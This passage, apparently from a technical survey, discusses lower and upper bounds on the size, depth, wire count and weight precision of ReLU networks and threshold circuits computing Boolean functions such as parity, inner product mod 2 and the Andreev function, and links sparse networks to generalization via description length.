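A more useful theorem would concern networks that answer yes or no with weights of limited precision. Krishnan and Mossel show that it would also settle a major open problem. Suppose someone proved that no constant-depth ReLU network with polynomial width and polynomially many bits per weight computes some explicit Boolean function. That function would lie outside TC0, because replacing each gate of a TC0 threshold circuit with a pair of ReLU neurons gives such a network. A theorem ruling out only networks up to some fixed depth would likewise rule out threshold circuits up to a proportional depth.

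Circuit theory has nothing close to this. For depth-two threshold circuits, the known lower bounds are still fixed powers of n. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves a bound of n^(2.5−ε) for any ε > 0, and its hard function takes exponential time to compute even with a solver for NP problems. There is a stronger recent bound for a weaker kind of circuit. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), an OpenAI paper gives an explicit function whose depth-three circuits of AND and OR gates need size greater than 2^(c√n) for every constant c. That bound does not cover threshold gates, which can compute functions, such as majority, that small constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates cannot.

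A similar obstacle applies to real inputs. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (Vardi, Reichman and colleagues, 2021) calls a function benign if its slope is at most polynomial in the number of inputs and an algorithm can evaluate it in exponential time. If polynomial-size networks with three hidden layers could not approximate some benign function, then some problem solvable in exponential time would have no polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth two. Whether such a problem exists has also been open for decades. The proof uses one hidden layer to round each real input to a few bits, then runs a threshold circuit on the bits. The rounding has little effect on the function's value because the function is not steep.

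The theorems above avoid these obstacles. Telgarsky's function is too steep to be benign. The bounds of Safran and of Krishnan and Mossel apply to exact computation, and the functions they use are easy to approximate.

### The natural-proofs obstacle

There is also a reason to expect familiar methods to fail. To prove that a function needs large circuits, researchers often find a property that the function has and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich pointed out in the 1990s that a sizeable share of all Boolean functions usually have the property, and that a computer can usually check for it quickly when given the whole truth table. They called proofs of this kind natural.

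A property of this kind helps tell whether a truth table came from a small circuit or was filled in at random. Cryptographers try to build pseudorandom functions, which no fast test can distinguish from random ones. Naor and Reingold designed some that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute. If those functions are as secure as cryptographers believe, no natural proof can show that a function lies outside TC0. Vardi and colleagues find that this obstacle already applies to benign functions on real inputs at five hidden layers.

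Krishnan and Mossel's proof is not natural, because linear independence is a property of real outputs and has no meaning for a table of zeros and ones. They caution that this alone brings no progress on Boolean circuits. They suggest looking for a function whose outputs are independent and also stay measurably far from anything a shallow network can produce, even after rounding to polynomially many bits. The product function does not meet this condition. Finding a function that does would give a lower bound for threshold circuits, which is hard to prove.

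### Neuron bounds that hold at any depth

Some lower bounds apply to the total number of neurons, however they are arranged in layers. The standard example is inner product mod 2, the function of two n-bit strings that is hard for one hidden layer when the weights are small. Vardi and colleagues proved that every ReLU network that computes it has at least on the order of n/log n neurons. The same paper improves this to order n for exact computation. The two-layer network described earlier has 2n neurons, so the order-n bound is tight up to a constant factor.

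The proof converts a network into a communication protocol. Alice knows one input string, Bob knows the other, and both know the network's weights. They go through the neurons in order and work out which are on. Once they know this for the earlier neurons, the sum inside the next neuron is a linear function of the input bits, so it splits into a number that Alice can compute plus a number that Bob can compute. The neuron is on if Alice's number exceeds the negative of Bob's. A referee compares these two values and announces only which is larger, so one announcement per neuron, plus one for the output, reveals the answer. Inner product mod 2 is known to need on the order of n announcements, so a network of any depth needs on the order of n neurons to compute it.

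The weaker bound survives because it also covers approximation. Without a referee, Alice and Bob can compare their numbers by exchanging about log n bits and accepting a small chance of error, which gives n/log n. This version tolerates a network that is wrong on a small share of inputs. To find the inner product of x and y, the players pick random strings x′ and y′ and use the identity

IP(x, y) = IP(x + x′, y + y′) + IP(x + x′, y′) + IP(x′, y + y′) + IP(x′, y′),

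where all sums are mod 2. Each of the four terms on the right is the inner product of two random strings, so a network that is right on most inputs probably gets all four right.

No comparable method proves that an explicit function needs more than a linear number of neurons. A threshold circuit converts into a ReLU network with two neurons per gate, so a faster-growing lower bound for a polynomial-time function would also show that the function has no threshold circuit of linear size. Vardi and colleagues list finding such a function as a longstanding open problem. The corresponding problem for circuits of two-input gates was solved in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that an OpenAI model proved a lower bound of n times a power of log n for deciding whether all items in a list are different. That result does not settle the question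 for neurons, because a neuron can take all n inputs at once.

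## How many non-zero weights particular rules need

In a network with n inputs and a single hidden layer of G neurons, each hidden neuron has between one and n input connections and one output connection, so the network has between 2G and (n + 1)G connections. With 100 inputs, two such networks with the same number of neurons can differ about fiftyfold in their number of connections. Parity is a good test case because adding one neuron to a network that computes it removes nearly all of the connections.

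### Parity counted three ways

The zigzag network for parity has one hidden layer of n neurons, each of which adds up all n bits. That takes n² input weights. Every neuron but the first has a bias, which adds n − 1, and the output has n weights. The total is n² + 2n − 1 non-zero weights, counting biases.

All n zigzag neurons compute the same sum s = x1 + … + xn and differ only in their biases, so a network with two hidden layers can compute the sum once. Its first layer is the single neuron max(0, x1 + … + xn), which outputs s because s is never negative. The n zigzag neurons form the second layer and take only s as input. The summing neuron has n weights, the second layer has n weights and n − 1 biases, and the output has n weights, for a total of 4n − 1.

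A deeper network replaces the zigzag with repeated folding. Let N be the smallest power of two that is at least n. Starting from u = s, a layer of two neurons computes

max(0, u) − 2 max(0, u − N/2),

which is u when u ≤ N/2 and N − u otherwise. N is even, so the result is odd exactly when u is odd, and it is at most N/2. The next layer folds at N/4, and so on until the value is 0 or 1, which is the parity. This is the tent function again, rescaled. For 8 bits the folds are at 4, 2 and 1. A sum of 7 becomes 1, 1 and 1, and a sum of 6 becomes 2, 2 and 0.

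With k = log2(N) folds, this network has n + 5k non-zero numbers: n weights in the summing neuron, three numbers in the first fold, five in each later fold (where both neurons read both outputs of the previous fold) and two at the output.

| network | hidden layers | neurons | non-zero weights | 8 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zigzag on the bits | 1 | n | n² + 2n − 1 | 79 | 10,199 |
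| summing neuron, then zigzag | 2 | n + 1 | 4n − 1 | 31 | 399 |
| summing neuron, then folds | k + 1 | 2k + 1 | n + 5k | 23 | 135 |

The large reduction in parameters comes from a hidden layer with a single neuron. Of the 4n + 2 weights and biases in the two-layer network, only three are zero, and all three are biases.

Extra depth after the second layer saves far fewer weights. Parity depends on every bit, so any network for it has at least n non-zero weights, and the folding network for 100 bits is within 35 of that minimum. An intermediate design with four hidden layers computes the parity of 100 bits with 158 non-zero weights. One neuron sums the bits, a ten-piece zigzag folds the range 0–100 down to 0–10, a single neuron collects the result, and a second ten-piece zigzag gives the parity.

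Translating a circuit gate by gate takes more non-zero weights. For n input bits, where n is a power of two, a tree of two-bit XOR gates, each built from two ReLU neurons, has 7n − 7 non-zero weights. For 8 bits that is 49, compared with 23 for the folding network.

### Rules that depend only on a count

A function of n bits is symmetric if it depends only on how many of the bits are 1. Let F(s) be its value when s bits are 1. The two-layer construction computes it as

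F(0) + (F(1) − F(0)) max(0, s) + Σ (F(k+1) − 2F(k) + F(k−1)) max(0, s − k),

where k runs from 1 to n − 1 and each coefficient is the change of slope at k. This takes at most 4n non-zero weights, and the values F(s) can be any real numbers. The rule "the number of 1s is a multiple of three" reaches the maximum, with 32 non-zero weights for 8 bits.

If the slope does not change at k, the network can drop the second-layer neuron for k. Each remaining second-layer neuron adds at most three non-zero weights, so slightly more than n are enough for symmetric rules with few bends. "At least half of the bits are 1" has two bends, so n + 6 are enough. A direct threshold gate, in which two ReLU neurons each take every bit as input, uses 2n + 4. For 100 bits, the totals are 106 and 204.

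The summing neuron also reduces the number of non-zero weights for rules that are not symmetric but involve counting. Inner product mod 2 on two 100-bit strings takes 10,499 non-zero weights in the network with two hidden layers described earlier, because each of its 100 parity neurons takes input from all 100 ANDs. Inserting a layer with one summing neuron reduces that to 699.

### Why threshold circuits need more wires

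A threshold gate outputs a single bit, so it can't pass the sum on to the next layer. In 1997 this was shown to have a price at every fixed depth. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks (1997), in *Size–Depth Tradeoffs for Threshold Circuits*, proved that a threshold circuit with h hidden layers that computes parity has at least

n^(1 + 1/(3^h − 1)) / (3√2)

wires, whatever its weights. The exponent is 1.5 for one hidden layer, 1.125 for two and about 1.04 for three. A more careful version of the proof replaces the 3 in 3^h with 2.41. The best known circuits have an exponent of the same form with 1.62, so the excess over linear really does shrink exponentially with depth.

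The proof removes the circuit's layers one at a time by fixing some input bits. Its main lemma is that, for any layer of threshold gates with δn wires on n bits, some bits can be fixed so that at least n/(4δ² + 2) stay free and every gate in the layer depends on at most one free bit. Each gate then computes a constant, a free bit or its negation, so the next layer can take the free bits directly as inputs.

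A threshold circuit with two hidden layers and two million wires cannot compute the parity of a million bits. Here δ is at most 2, so applying the lemma once removes the first hidden layer and leaves at least 55,555 bits free. The remaining circuit still has at most two million wires, or at most about 36 per free bit. Applying the lemma again removes the second hidden layer and leaves at least ten bits free. Only the output gate remains, and fixing half of a threshold gate's inputs can always make it constant. The circuit's output is then constant while five bits are still free, but parity changes whenever any one bit changes.

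The lemma is false for ReLU neurons. The summing neuron has n wires, so δ = 1, and the lemma would leave n/6 bits free and make the neuron depend on at most one of them. But its output max(0, s) changes with every free bit, however the others are fixed. A later neuron that receives this output through one wire depends on all the free bits, so the number of wires no longer limits how many bits each neuron depends on.

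A wire carrying s could be counted as several wires carrying bits, one for each binary digit of s. For 100 bits, s has 101 possible values and needs seven binary digits. Counting this way raises the two-layer network's total to about n log n wires, which is still below n^1.125 when n is large. The threshold circuit cannot compute those digits in a few layers with so few wires.

Because of its constants, the formula for two hidden layers gives more than the trivial n wires only above 104,976 bits, and more than the ReLU network's 3n wires (leaving out biases) only above about 689 million bits. *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2015) extends the super-linear bound to circuits that do only slightly better than guessing on random inputs.

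### Sigmoid networks

The advantage is not specific to ReLUs. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, from November 2026, proves that a sigmoid network with two hidden layers can compute every symmetric function with 3n wires. The construction is the same as for ReLUs, but with sigmoid neurons. The first hidden layer is a single neuron that outputs the sigmoid of s/n. Each of the n neurons in the second layer takes only that value as input and tests whether s is at least some k, and the output neuron combines the tests.

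The sigmoid squeezes the counts together, so the network needs larger weights. For 100 bits, neighbouring counts are guaranteed to differ by at least 1/600 at the summing neuron's output, and the next layer multiplies by about 8,300 to tell them apart. The final outputs for yes and no differ by at least 1/4. The ReLU network for parity gives an exact output with no weight larger than 2 and no bias larger than 99.

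With one hidden layer, the same paper proves that parity needs on the order of n²/log² n wires if the weights grow at most polynomially with n and the gap is noticeable. The proof generalizes the one for threshold circuits in Paturi and Saks's *On Threshold Circuits for Parity*. It replaces the network with a fraction of two polynomials that has the right sign on every input. For any number d, a neuron that reads at most d bits equals a polynomial of degree at most d. In a network with W wires, at most W/d neurons read more than d bits, and a fraction of degree about log² n approximates each of them closely enough. The degrees add when the fractions are added, so the whole network becomes a fraction of degree about d + (W/d) log² n. The best choice of d makes this about √W × log n.

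A fraction P/Q whose sign gives parity must have degree at least n/2. The product PQ has the same sign as P/Q. Averaging PQ over all inputs with s ones gives a polynomial in s that changes sign between each pair of neighbouring integers from 0 to n. This polynomial has at least n roots, so PQ has degree at least n. P or Q therefore has degree at least n/2, which gives the bound on W.

The paper states this theorem for any activation that rises from 0 to 1, is not too steep and is well approximated by ratios of polynomials, such as the ramp from 0 to 1. The theorem also covers ReLU networks with polynomially bounded weights, because each neuron's sum then lies between −a and a for some polynomially large a, and on that range the neuron equals a times a ramp. For parity, the zigzag network has n² + 2n − 1 non-zero weights, which is within a factor of about log² n of the fewest possible with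 one hidden layer and weights of this size.

### Random restrictions

Impagliazzo and colleagues choose which input bits to fix by looking at the circuit. A random restriction is simpler and gives stronger bounds for one hidden layer. It sets most of the input bits by coin flips, without looking at the circuit, and leaves m of them free.

If a gate tests whether at least 5,000 of 10,000 bits are 1, and all but ten of the bits are fixed at random, then about 4,995 of the fixed bits will be 1, give or take 50. The ten free bits can change the gate's output only if that number is between 4,990 and 4,999, which happens about 8% of the time. More generally, if a gate has n equally weighted inputs and m of them are left free, the chance that its output still depends on the free bits is about m/√n.

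Kane and Williams (2015), in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, proved the same estimate for arbitrary weights, using a 1943 lemma of Littlewood and Offord. By this lemma, if k of the weights in a sum are at least as large as the length of an interval, a random choice of bits puts the sum in that interval with probability at most a constant times 1/√k.

A bound on wires also has to account for gates with few inputs. A gate that reads only ℓ of the n bits rarely reads two free ones, and a gate that depends on a single free bit is just a wire. The chance that a gate still depends on more than one free bit is at most about ℓ × (m/n)^1.5. Summed over all gates, this means that at most about W × (m/n)^1.5 gates survive on average, where W is the number of wires.

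Now apply this to the Andreev function, the lookup-table function from the section on one hidden layer. With about log n bits left free, it can become any function of those bits, and most such functions need at least n/log² n threshold gates. So W × (log n/n)^1.5 must be at least about n/log² n, which gives

W ≥ n^2.5 / log^3.5 n,

up to a constant. The same calculation for gates gives n^1.5/log³ n. Both bounds hold even if the circuit only has to be right on 51% of inputs.

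Kane and Williams also construct circuits for the Andreev function, using about n³/log n threshold gates with one hidden layer, or a number of majority gates proportional to n with two. A ReLU network with more layers can compute the function with few non-zero weights. On 2,048 bits, of which the function uses 2,044, a network with four hidden layers can sum each of the ten rows, turn the sums into ten parity bits, and then test the address with one neuron per table entry. This takes 20,453 non-zero weights, about ten per input bit. More than half of them belong to the 1,024 neurons that test the address, because each reads all ten parity bits.

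For two hidden layers, Kane and Williams change the function by encoding the lookup table with an error-correcting code before the lookup. The n^2.5 bound then holds for threshold circuits whose output gate takes a plain majority vote. Their method also shows that a circuit needs only about √n gates and n^1.5 wires to agree with parity on 99% of inputs, because the sum s of a random input's bits nearly always lies within a few multiples of √n of n/2. For 10,000 bits, about 260 values of s cover 99% of the inputs.

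### A near-cubic bound for a less explicit function

*Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) raises the exponent in the wire lower bound from 2.5 to almost 3 for threshold circuits with one hidden layer and arbitrary weights. Such circuits need at least a constant times n³/log^12 n wires to compute the paper's hard function, even with accuracy only an inverse polynomial in n above random guessing. This function is much less explicit than Andreev's, because computing it may take exponential time even with a solver for NP problems.

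The proof follows Williams's approach of turning a fast algorithm for analysing circuits into a lower bound. The algorithm leaves about log n input bits free, choosing those that the fewest wires touch. If the circuit has W wires, these bits touch only about W log n/n gates, even if the circuit has a huge number of gates with few inputs each. The running time depends on the square root of this number, and the algorithm beats brute force while that square root stays below n. Ignoring logarithms, this holds when W is below about n³, which gives the cube in the bound.

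The logarithms are large. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, n³/log^12 n exceeds n only beyond about 600 million bits.

Neither Nag's result nor the n^(2.5−ε) bound on gates by Chen, Tal and Wang implies the other. A circuit with n³ wires could have as few as about n² gates, and a bound of n^2.5 gates guarantees only about n^2.5 wires.

### What this gives for ReLU networks

Kane and Williams's bound carries over to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but is weaker by a factor of about n. A ReLU neuron with ℓ inputs is a weighted sum of ℓ + 1 threshold gates on the same inputs, so replacing every neuron turns a ReLU network with W wires into a threshold circuit with at most (n + 1)W wires. Since that circuit needs about n^2.5 wires to compute the Andreev function, the ReLU network needs at least about n^1.5/log^3.5 n. That factor comes from the conversion, so a direct proof might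 give a stronger bound. The bound holds for arbitrary weights, even if the output only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off. The same conversion gives a lower bound of about n² wires, up to logarithmic factors, for Nag's function.

For two hidden layers, the closest result is the sigmoid paper's extension of Kane and Williams, which shows that a polynomial-time function needs about n^2.5 wires when the weights are polynomially bounded and the gap is noticeable. The argument should also work for ReLU networks, since most ReLU neurons become exactly linear after a restriction, but the paper proves it only for sigmoids.

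For ReLU networks with two hidden layers and unrestricted weights, or with any larger fixed number of layers, nobody appears to have proved a super-linear lower bound on the number of wires for any explicit Boolean function, if the weights and the values that neurons pass on can have unlimited precision. For sigmoid networks of large constant depth, the November 2026 paper lists the question as open even with polynomial weights. The strongest general result is still the bound of Vardi and colleagues for inner product mod 2, which is linear in n. Parity and the other symmetric functions cannot give a super-linear bound, because 4n non-zero weights are enough to compute any of them.

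Kane and Williams, citing Allender and Koucký, point out that for some functions with circuits of logarithmic depth, proving that the function needs n^1.1 threshold gates at every constant depth would put it outside TC0. A ReLU network can simulate a threshold circuit with two neurons per gate, so a lower bound of n^1.1 neurons at every constant depth would have the same effect. A wire bound whose exponent falls towards 1 as depth grows, like the one for parity in threshold circuits, would not be enough to show this.

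If every weight, and every value a neuron passes on, must fit in a fixed number of bits, such as eight, a circuit of two-input gates can simulate the network with a constant number of gates per wire. OpenAI's lower bound for deciding whether all items in a list are different therefore applies, so a network that does this needs a number of wires that grows slightly faster than linearly with the length of the list, at any depth. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt OpenAI's computer-checked proof and added a formal proof of the step to two-input gates. According to the audit, the exponent in the bound has no explicit value yet, so the list length at which the extra factor becomes noticeable is unknown.

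## Non-zero weights as a measure of how complex a rule is

The AND of 100 bits takes 102 non-zero weights, "at least half of the bits are 1" takes at most 106, and parity takes at most 135. These rules are easy to state, while a truth table filled in by coin flips is not and needs vastly more weights. This suggests measuring a rule's complexity by the smallest number of non-zero weights in any ReLU network that computes it exactly. The network may have any depth, because limiting depth can greatly increase the number needed, as the networks for parity illustrate.

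### Counting networks

We can write a network down as a list of its non-zero weights, one per line. Each line gives the two nodes that the weight connects and the weight's value. A bias counts as a connection from a constant input that is always 1.

A network with W non-zero weights has at most W neurons, since every neuron that matters has at least one outgoing connection. The n inputs, the constant and the output bring the total to at most 2W nodes, as long as W is at least n + 2. Naming one of 2W nodes takes log W + 1 bits, with logarithms to base 2. If each value takes b bits, the whole list takes

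W(2 log W + b + 2) bits,

or roughly W(2 log W + b). There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits, so, as noted at the start, networks with W weights can cover them all only if the list is at least 2^n bits long. Each missing bit halves the share of functions that they can cover, so a list that is slightly too short already misses nearly all of them.

For n = 10, a truth table has 1,024 rows. With 48 weights of 8 bits each, the list takes 1,016 bits, so such networks compute at most about one function in 230. The order of its lines doesn't affect the network, so the list wastes some bits. Allowing for this replaces 2 log W by about log W, and the improved bound shows that fewer than one in a million functions of ten bits has a network with 58 or fewer 8-bit weights. By the same calculation, most functions of 20 bits need about 39,000 weights, and most functions of 40 bits need about 24 billion.

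Kratsios and colleagues obtain their upper bound of order 2^n for every Boolean function by using up to 5n weights for each of about 2^n/n gates. This is more than needed, because their building blocks process n pairs of bits at once and each gate has only one pair. The AND and OR neurons described earlier need only two input weights and a bias per gate, since the next neuron can absorb any negation. If connections may skip layers, the total is about 3 × 2^n/n weights, all equal to 1 or −1.

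For weights with a fixed number of bits, the counting bound approaches 2^n/n as n grows, so the upper and lower bounds end up about a factor of three apart. The gap is wider at n = 10, where the tree of switches described earlier computes any rule with about 3,400 weights, but the counting bound shows only that the hardest rule needs at least 59.

### Short descriptions and generalization

A network's weights describe the rule it computes, so a rule that a small network can compute has a short description. Statisticians have long used description length to choose between explanations. Under the minimum description length principle, they choose the shortest description that fits the data. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) applies this principle to ReLU networks.

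They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and for-loops, and translate each statement into a few layers. A loop becomes a block of layers repeated B + 1 times, where B is the largest value any variable can take, and switches make the extra repetitions do nothing. They describe a network by listing every weight, including zeros, but can abbreviate repetition, as in "repeat this block k times". A loop therefore adds about as much to the description as one copy of its block.

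Suppose a program has L statements and V variables, none of which exceeds B. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that some network agrees with the program on every allowed input and has a description length of at most order L³V² log B. They then draw

T = (c L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples labelled by the program, where c is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortest network that fits the examples is wrong on at most a share ε of new inputs.

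The proof is another counting argument. About e^s networks, up to a constant in the exponent, have descriptions of length s. If two of them disagree on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that they agree on all T examples is at most (1 − ε)^T. When T is large enough, it is unlikely that any such pair of short networks agrees on all the examples. The program's own network and the shortest fitting network are both short and agree on all the examples, so they probably agree on nearly all inputs.

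The main example is testing whether a number up to N is prime. The program multiplies all pairs of numbers from 2 up to the input and checks whether any product equals the input. It has 11 statements, 9 variables and values up to N². The average error of the shortest fitting network is at most of order (ln N)/T. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error of about 1/ln N. The guarantee is therefore informative only when T is much larger than (ln N)².

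The constants are large, with L³V² equal to 107,811. When N is a million, even with c = 1, the bound guarantees a lower error than always answering "not prime" only beyond 41 million examples, more than the number of possible inputs. For N = 10^18 this takes about 370 million examples, a tiny fraction of the inputs. The theorem also gives no method for finding the shortest network.

A network built from a short program can have far more non-zero weights than one that stores every answer. For N equal to a million, B is 10^12, and the program has three nested loops because multiplication is itself a loop, so the innermost block appears about 10^36 times in the network. Storing the answers for all million numbers takes at most about six million weights. The program has a short description length because a repeated layer is counted once, whereas the number of non-zero weights includes every copy.

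The proof still works if the number of non-zero weights replaces the description length. For example, parity of 100 bits can be computed by a network with 135 non-zero weights, each of which fits in 8 bits. By the list above, there are at most 2^3261 networks of that size. A network that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs fits T random examples with probability at most 0.99^T. So after about 225,000 random examples, with 99% probability, the sparsest 8-bit network that fits them all is wrong on at most 1% of the 2^100 possible inputs.

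Chatterjee and Sudijono extend their theorem to data in which a share ρ of the labels is wrong. The error of the shortest network that fits the data is then of order ρ plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. They also describe a 2024 paper with a similar result for threshold networks that fit the data with the fewest weights.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (September 2026) describes an algorithm that searches for a small network instead of assuming that the smallest is already known. The algorithm takes part of a truth table as input and works in stages. Each stage picks the few input bits that most affect the remaining errors, fits a small logical formula to those bits, and combines it with the earlier formulas by XOR. The algorithm then translates the result into a ReLU network.

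If the algorithm uses m stages, each correcting a function of at most log n bits, the paper bounds the error after T examples by order √(m(n + log(m/δ))/T), provided the relevant bits can be identified from the data. Here too the bound depends on description length, since a truth table on log n bits has n entries and m such tables take mn bits to write down. In experiments on synthetic rules that depend on few bits, these networks did better than conventionally trained networks of the same depth and width in several settings with little data, and worse in others.

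### The same count in approximation and statistics

Approximation theorists also measure networks by their number of non-zero weights, usually written M. *Approximation of Nonlinear Functionals Using Deep ReLU Networks* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses M to express how accurately ReLU networks can approximate a map whose input is a whole function, such as a curve. In the simplest case, the error falls roughly like 1/log M, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of non-zero weights.

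A common statistical measure of a network's capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that networks of a given shape can label in every possible way. For threshold networks with W weights, it is at most of order W log W. Koiran and Sontag (1995), in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, showed that networks with continuous activations can reach order W². Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, traced the difference to depth. They showed that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with L layers is at most of order W L log W, and that some networks nearly reach this bound. So if weights can be arbitrary real numbers, the number of weights alone does not determine capacity.

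### Many networks, and the difficulty of finding the sparsest

Many networks compute the same function, so a rule's complexity is the smallest number of non-zero weights in any network that computes it. The count for any particular network is therefore only an upper bound, as the two networks for AND in the first section show.

Some differences between networks that compute the same function are superficial, such as doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it. Others are deeper, and *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) accounts for all of them. It translates each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, where a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1, and shows that step-by-step rewriting can transform any non-degenerate ReLU network into any other that computes the same function on a bounded box. Even when a large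 network can be rewritten as a smaller one, the steps may be hard to find.

Finding the minimum number of non-zero weights is hard in general. Even minimizing the number of neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers on real inputs. When the inputs are bits and each weight has b bits, a finite search would find the minimum, but there are about 10^48 possible lists of 20 weights with 8 bits each. The September 2026 algorithm doesn't even solve the smaller problem of finding the shortest OR of ANDs exactly, because exact methods scale too poorly. Instead, it runs a heuristic called Espresso on a few bits at a time. When the researchers ran Espresso on all the bits together, it exceeded their three-hour limit in the largest tests.

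Proving that a particular rule is complex is even harder. For functions that a simple program computes, the known lower bounds grow only about linearly with n when depth is unrestricted.

For some purposes, a small network is enough even if a smaller one exists. It proves that the rule is simple, and the generalization argument applies to it. In the parity example, any network with at most 135 weights of 8 bits each that fits the 225,000 examples has the same guarantee as the sparsest one.

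### Sparse wiring and sparse activity

"Sparse" can also describe a network in which only a few neurons are on for any given input. Circuit theorists define a network's energy as the largest number of neurons that can be on at once. Energy is independent of the number of weights.

Consider the rule "no position is 1 in both strings" for two strings of 100 bits. The network

max(0, 1 − Σ max(0, x_i + y_i − 1))

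computes it with 402 non-zero weights. If both strings are all ones, all 100 inner neurons are on. Building the same rule row by row, with a neuron for each pair of strings that satisfies it, keeps at most one neuron on at a time but uses 3^100 neurons, or about 5 × 10^47.

Uchizawa and Abe (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, show that this trade-off is unavoidable for threshold circuits. They prove that a circuit for this rule on two n-bit strings satisfies

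n ≤ e d (log s + log w + log n),

where e is the energy, d the depth including the output gate, s the number of gates and w the largest weight. The reason is that few active gates allow few activation patterns, and each pattern can account for only a limited part of the table of answers. For strings of 10,000 bits, a circuit with ten hidden layers, at most 11 gates on and weights up to 256 needs at least 2^61 gates. Uchizawa and Abe prove a similar but weaker inequality for ReLU networks whose weights and outputs have limited precision.

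A deeper network can achieve low energy, meaning few gates on at once, with fewer gates in total. For 100-bit strings, the construction keeps at most two gates on and needs at most 10,240 gates with ten hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the same formula gives an upper bound of 2^100 gates.

Sparse activations make a single answer easier to explain, because every neuron that is off can be ignored, but checking the whole rule means accounting for every connection, and that task is easier when the weights are sparse.

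### What a single weight can hide

The most serious objection concerns precision. A weight can be a very long number, and a network can use its digits as storage.

The selection function takes n data bits and an address of log n bits, and outputs the data bit at that address. A direct network uses one neuron per data bit, or 1,024 neurons for n = 1,024. A smaller network arranges the data in 32 rows of 32 bits. One neuron per row adds up its bits with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^31, which packs the row into a single number. The same neuron subtracts 2^32 for every address bit that does not match its row, so it outputs zero unless its row is the chosen one. Further layers extract the chosen row's bits from the top bit down and select the required one, using about four neurons per bit. The whole network has about 160 neurons if connections may skip layers.

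*VC Dimension in Circuit Complexity* (Koiran, 1995) gives upper and lower bounds for this function in several kinds of circuit. *VC-Dimension Bounds for Neural Circuits* (Musco, 2017) explains that circuits of piecewise-linear gates need order √n gates, however many bits the weights have, and that packing achieves this bound.

With b-bit weights, the requirement rises to order n/(log n + b) neurons. Once the data bits are fixed, they only shift each neuron's bias. Each shift is a sum of up to n weights of b bits, which takes at most about 2^(b + log n) values, so m neurons allow at most 2^(m(b + log n)) different functions of the address. The network must produce 2^n of these functions, one for each setting of the data bits. For 1,024 data bits and 8-bit weights, that requires at least 57 neurons.

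Packing reduces the number of neurons in this example, but it can't remove many non-zero weights. The output depends on all 1,034 input bits, so every network for the function has at least 1,034 non-zero weights. The weight count can understate a rule's complexity only if the long numbers encode the rule itself.

He and Papakonstantinou (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks*, show that a network can compute any Boolean function of n bits with order 2^(n/2) neurons and wires, far below 2^n/n. The network splits the input bits into two halves. For each setting of the first half, what remains of the function is a truth table with 2^(n/2) rows, which the network stores as the digits of one weight. Switches select the right weight, and a chain of threshold tests unpacks its digits and finds the row given by the second half. For 20 bits, the network stores 1,024 weights of 1,024 bits each, a total of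 1,048,576 bits, which is exactly the length of the full truth table.

This trick has limits. Turán and Vatan (1997), in *On the Computation of Boolean Functions by Analog Circuits of Bounded Fan-In*, proved that almost all functions need order 2^(n/2) gates in piecewise-linear circuits, even with arbitrary real constants. Unpacking also relies on amplifying small differences, so if each gate can only average two numbers instead of adding them, and the constants are bounded, the number of gates needed returns to 2^n/n.

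Unpacking the information in long weights also takes depth. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues imply that, for most functions, the number of weights times the number of layers must be at least of order 2^n/n, even when the weights are arbitrary. A ten-layer network can therefore use long weights to reduce its number of weights by at most about a factor of ten, up to constants. He and Papakonstantinou's network has on the order of 2^(n/2) layers.

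### Counting bits as well as weights

He and Papakonstantinou instead measure a network by its precision size, the total number of bits in the numerators and denominators of its weights. They prove that for large n some functions need a precision size above 2^(n−1)/n. The gate-by-gate network with weights of 1 and −1 has six such bits per gate, or about 6 × 2^n/n in total, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

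Counting bits can reverse a comparison between two networks. For two 30-bit numbers, the comparison network from the first section, which is just the weighted sum 1/2 + X − Y, takes 61 non-zero numbers, with weights as small as 2^(−30), and has a precision size of 1,053 bits. Alternatively, a network can compare the numbers bit by bit, starting from the lowest. If c records whether the first number is ahead so far, the next pair of bits x and y updates it to

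max(0, x − y + c) − max(0, x − y + c − 1).

The second network has 263 non-zero weights, all 1 or −1, and a precision size of 526 bits. The first network has about a quarter as many non-zero weights, but its precision size is twice as large. The second network's output is also exactly 0 or 1.

*On the Complexity of Neural Network Representations* (Kılıç, 2024) finds, however, that low-precision models of Boolean functions can need to be polynomially or even exponentially larger. One simple way to remove large weights is to replace a weight of 1,000 with 1,000 copies of the same input. For the 30-bit comparison, this would take about two billion wires into a single gate, whereas the bit-by-bit network needs 263 because it spreads the comparison over 30 hidden layers.

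Precision also affects how accurately networks approximate real-valued functions. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) studies how the smallest achievable error for functions of bounded slope depends on the number of bits per weight. It identifies a range with too few bits, one with too many, and one in between where networks use memory optimally, meaning that no other way of storing the functions in the same number of bits has an error of lower order.

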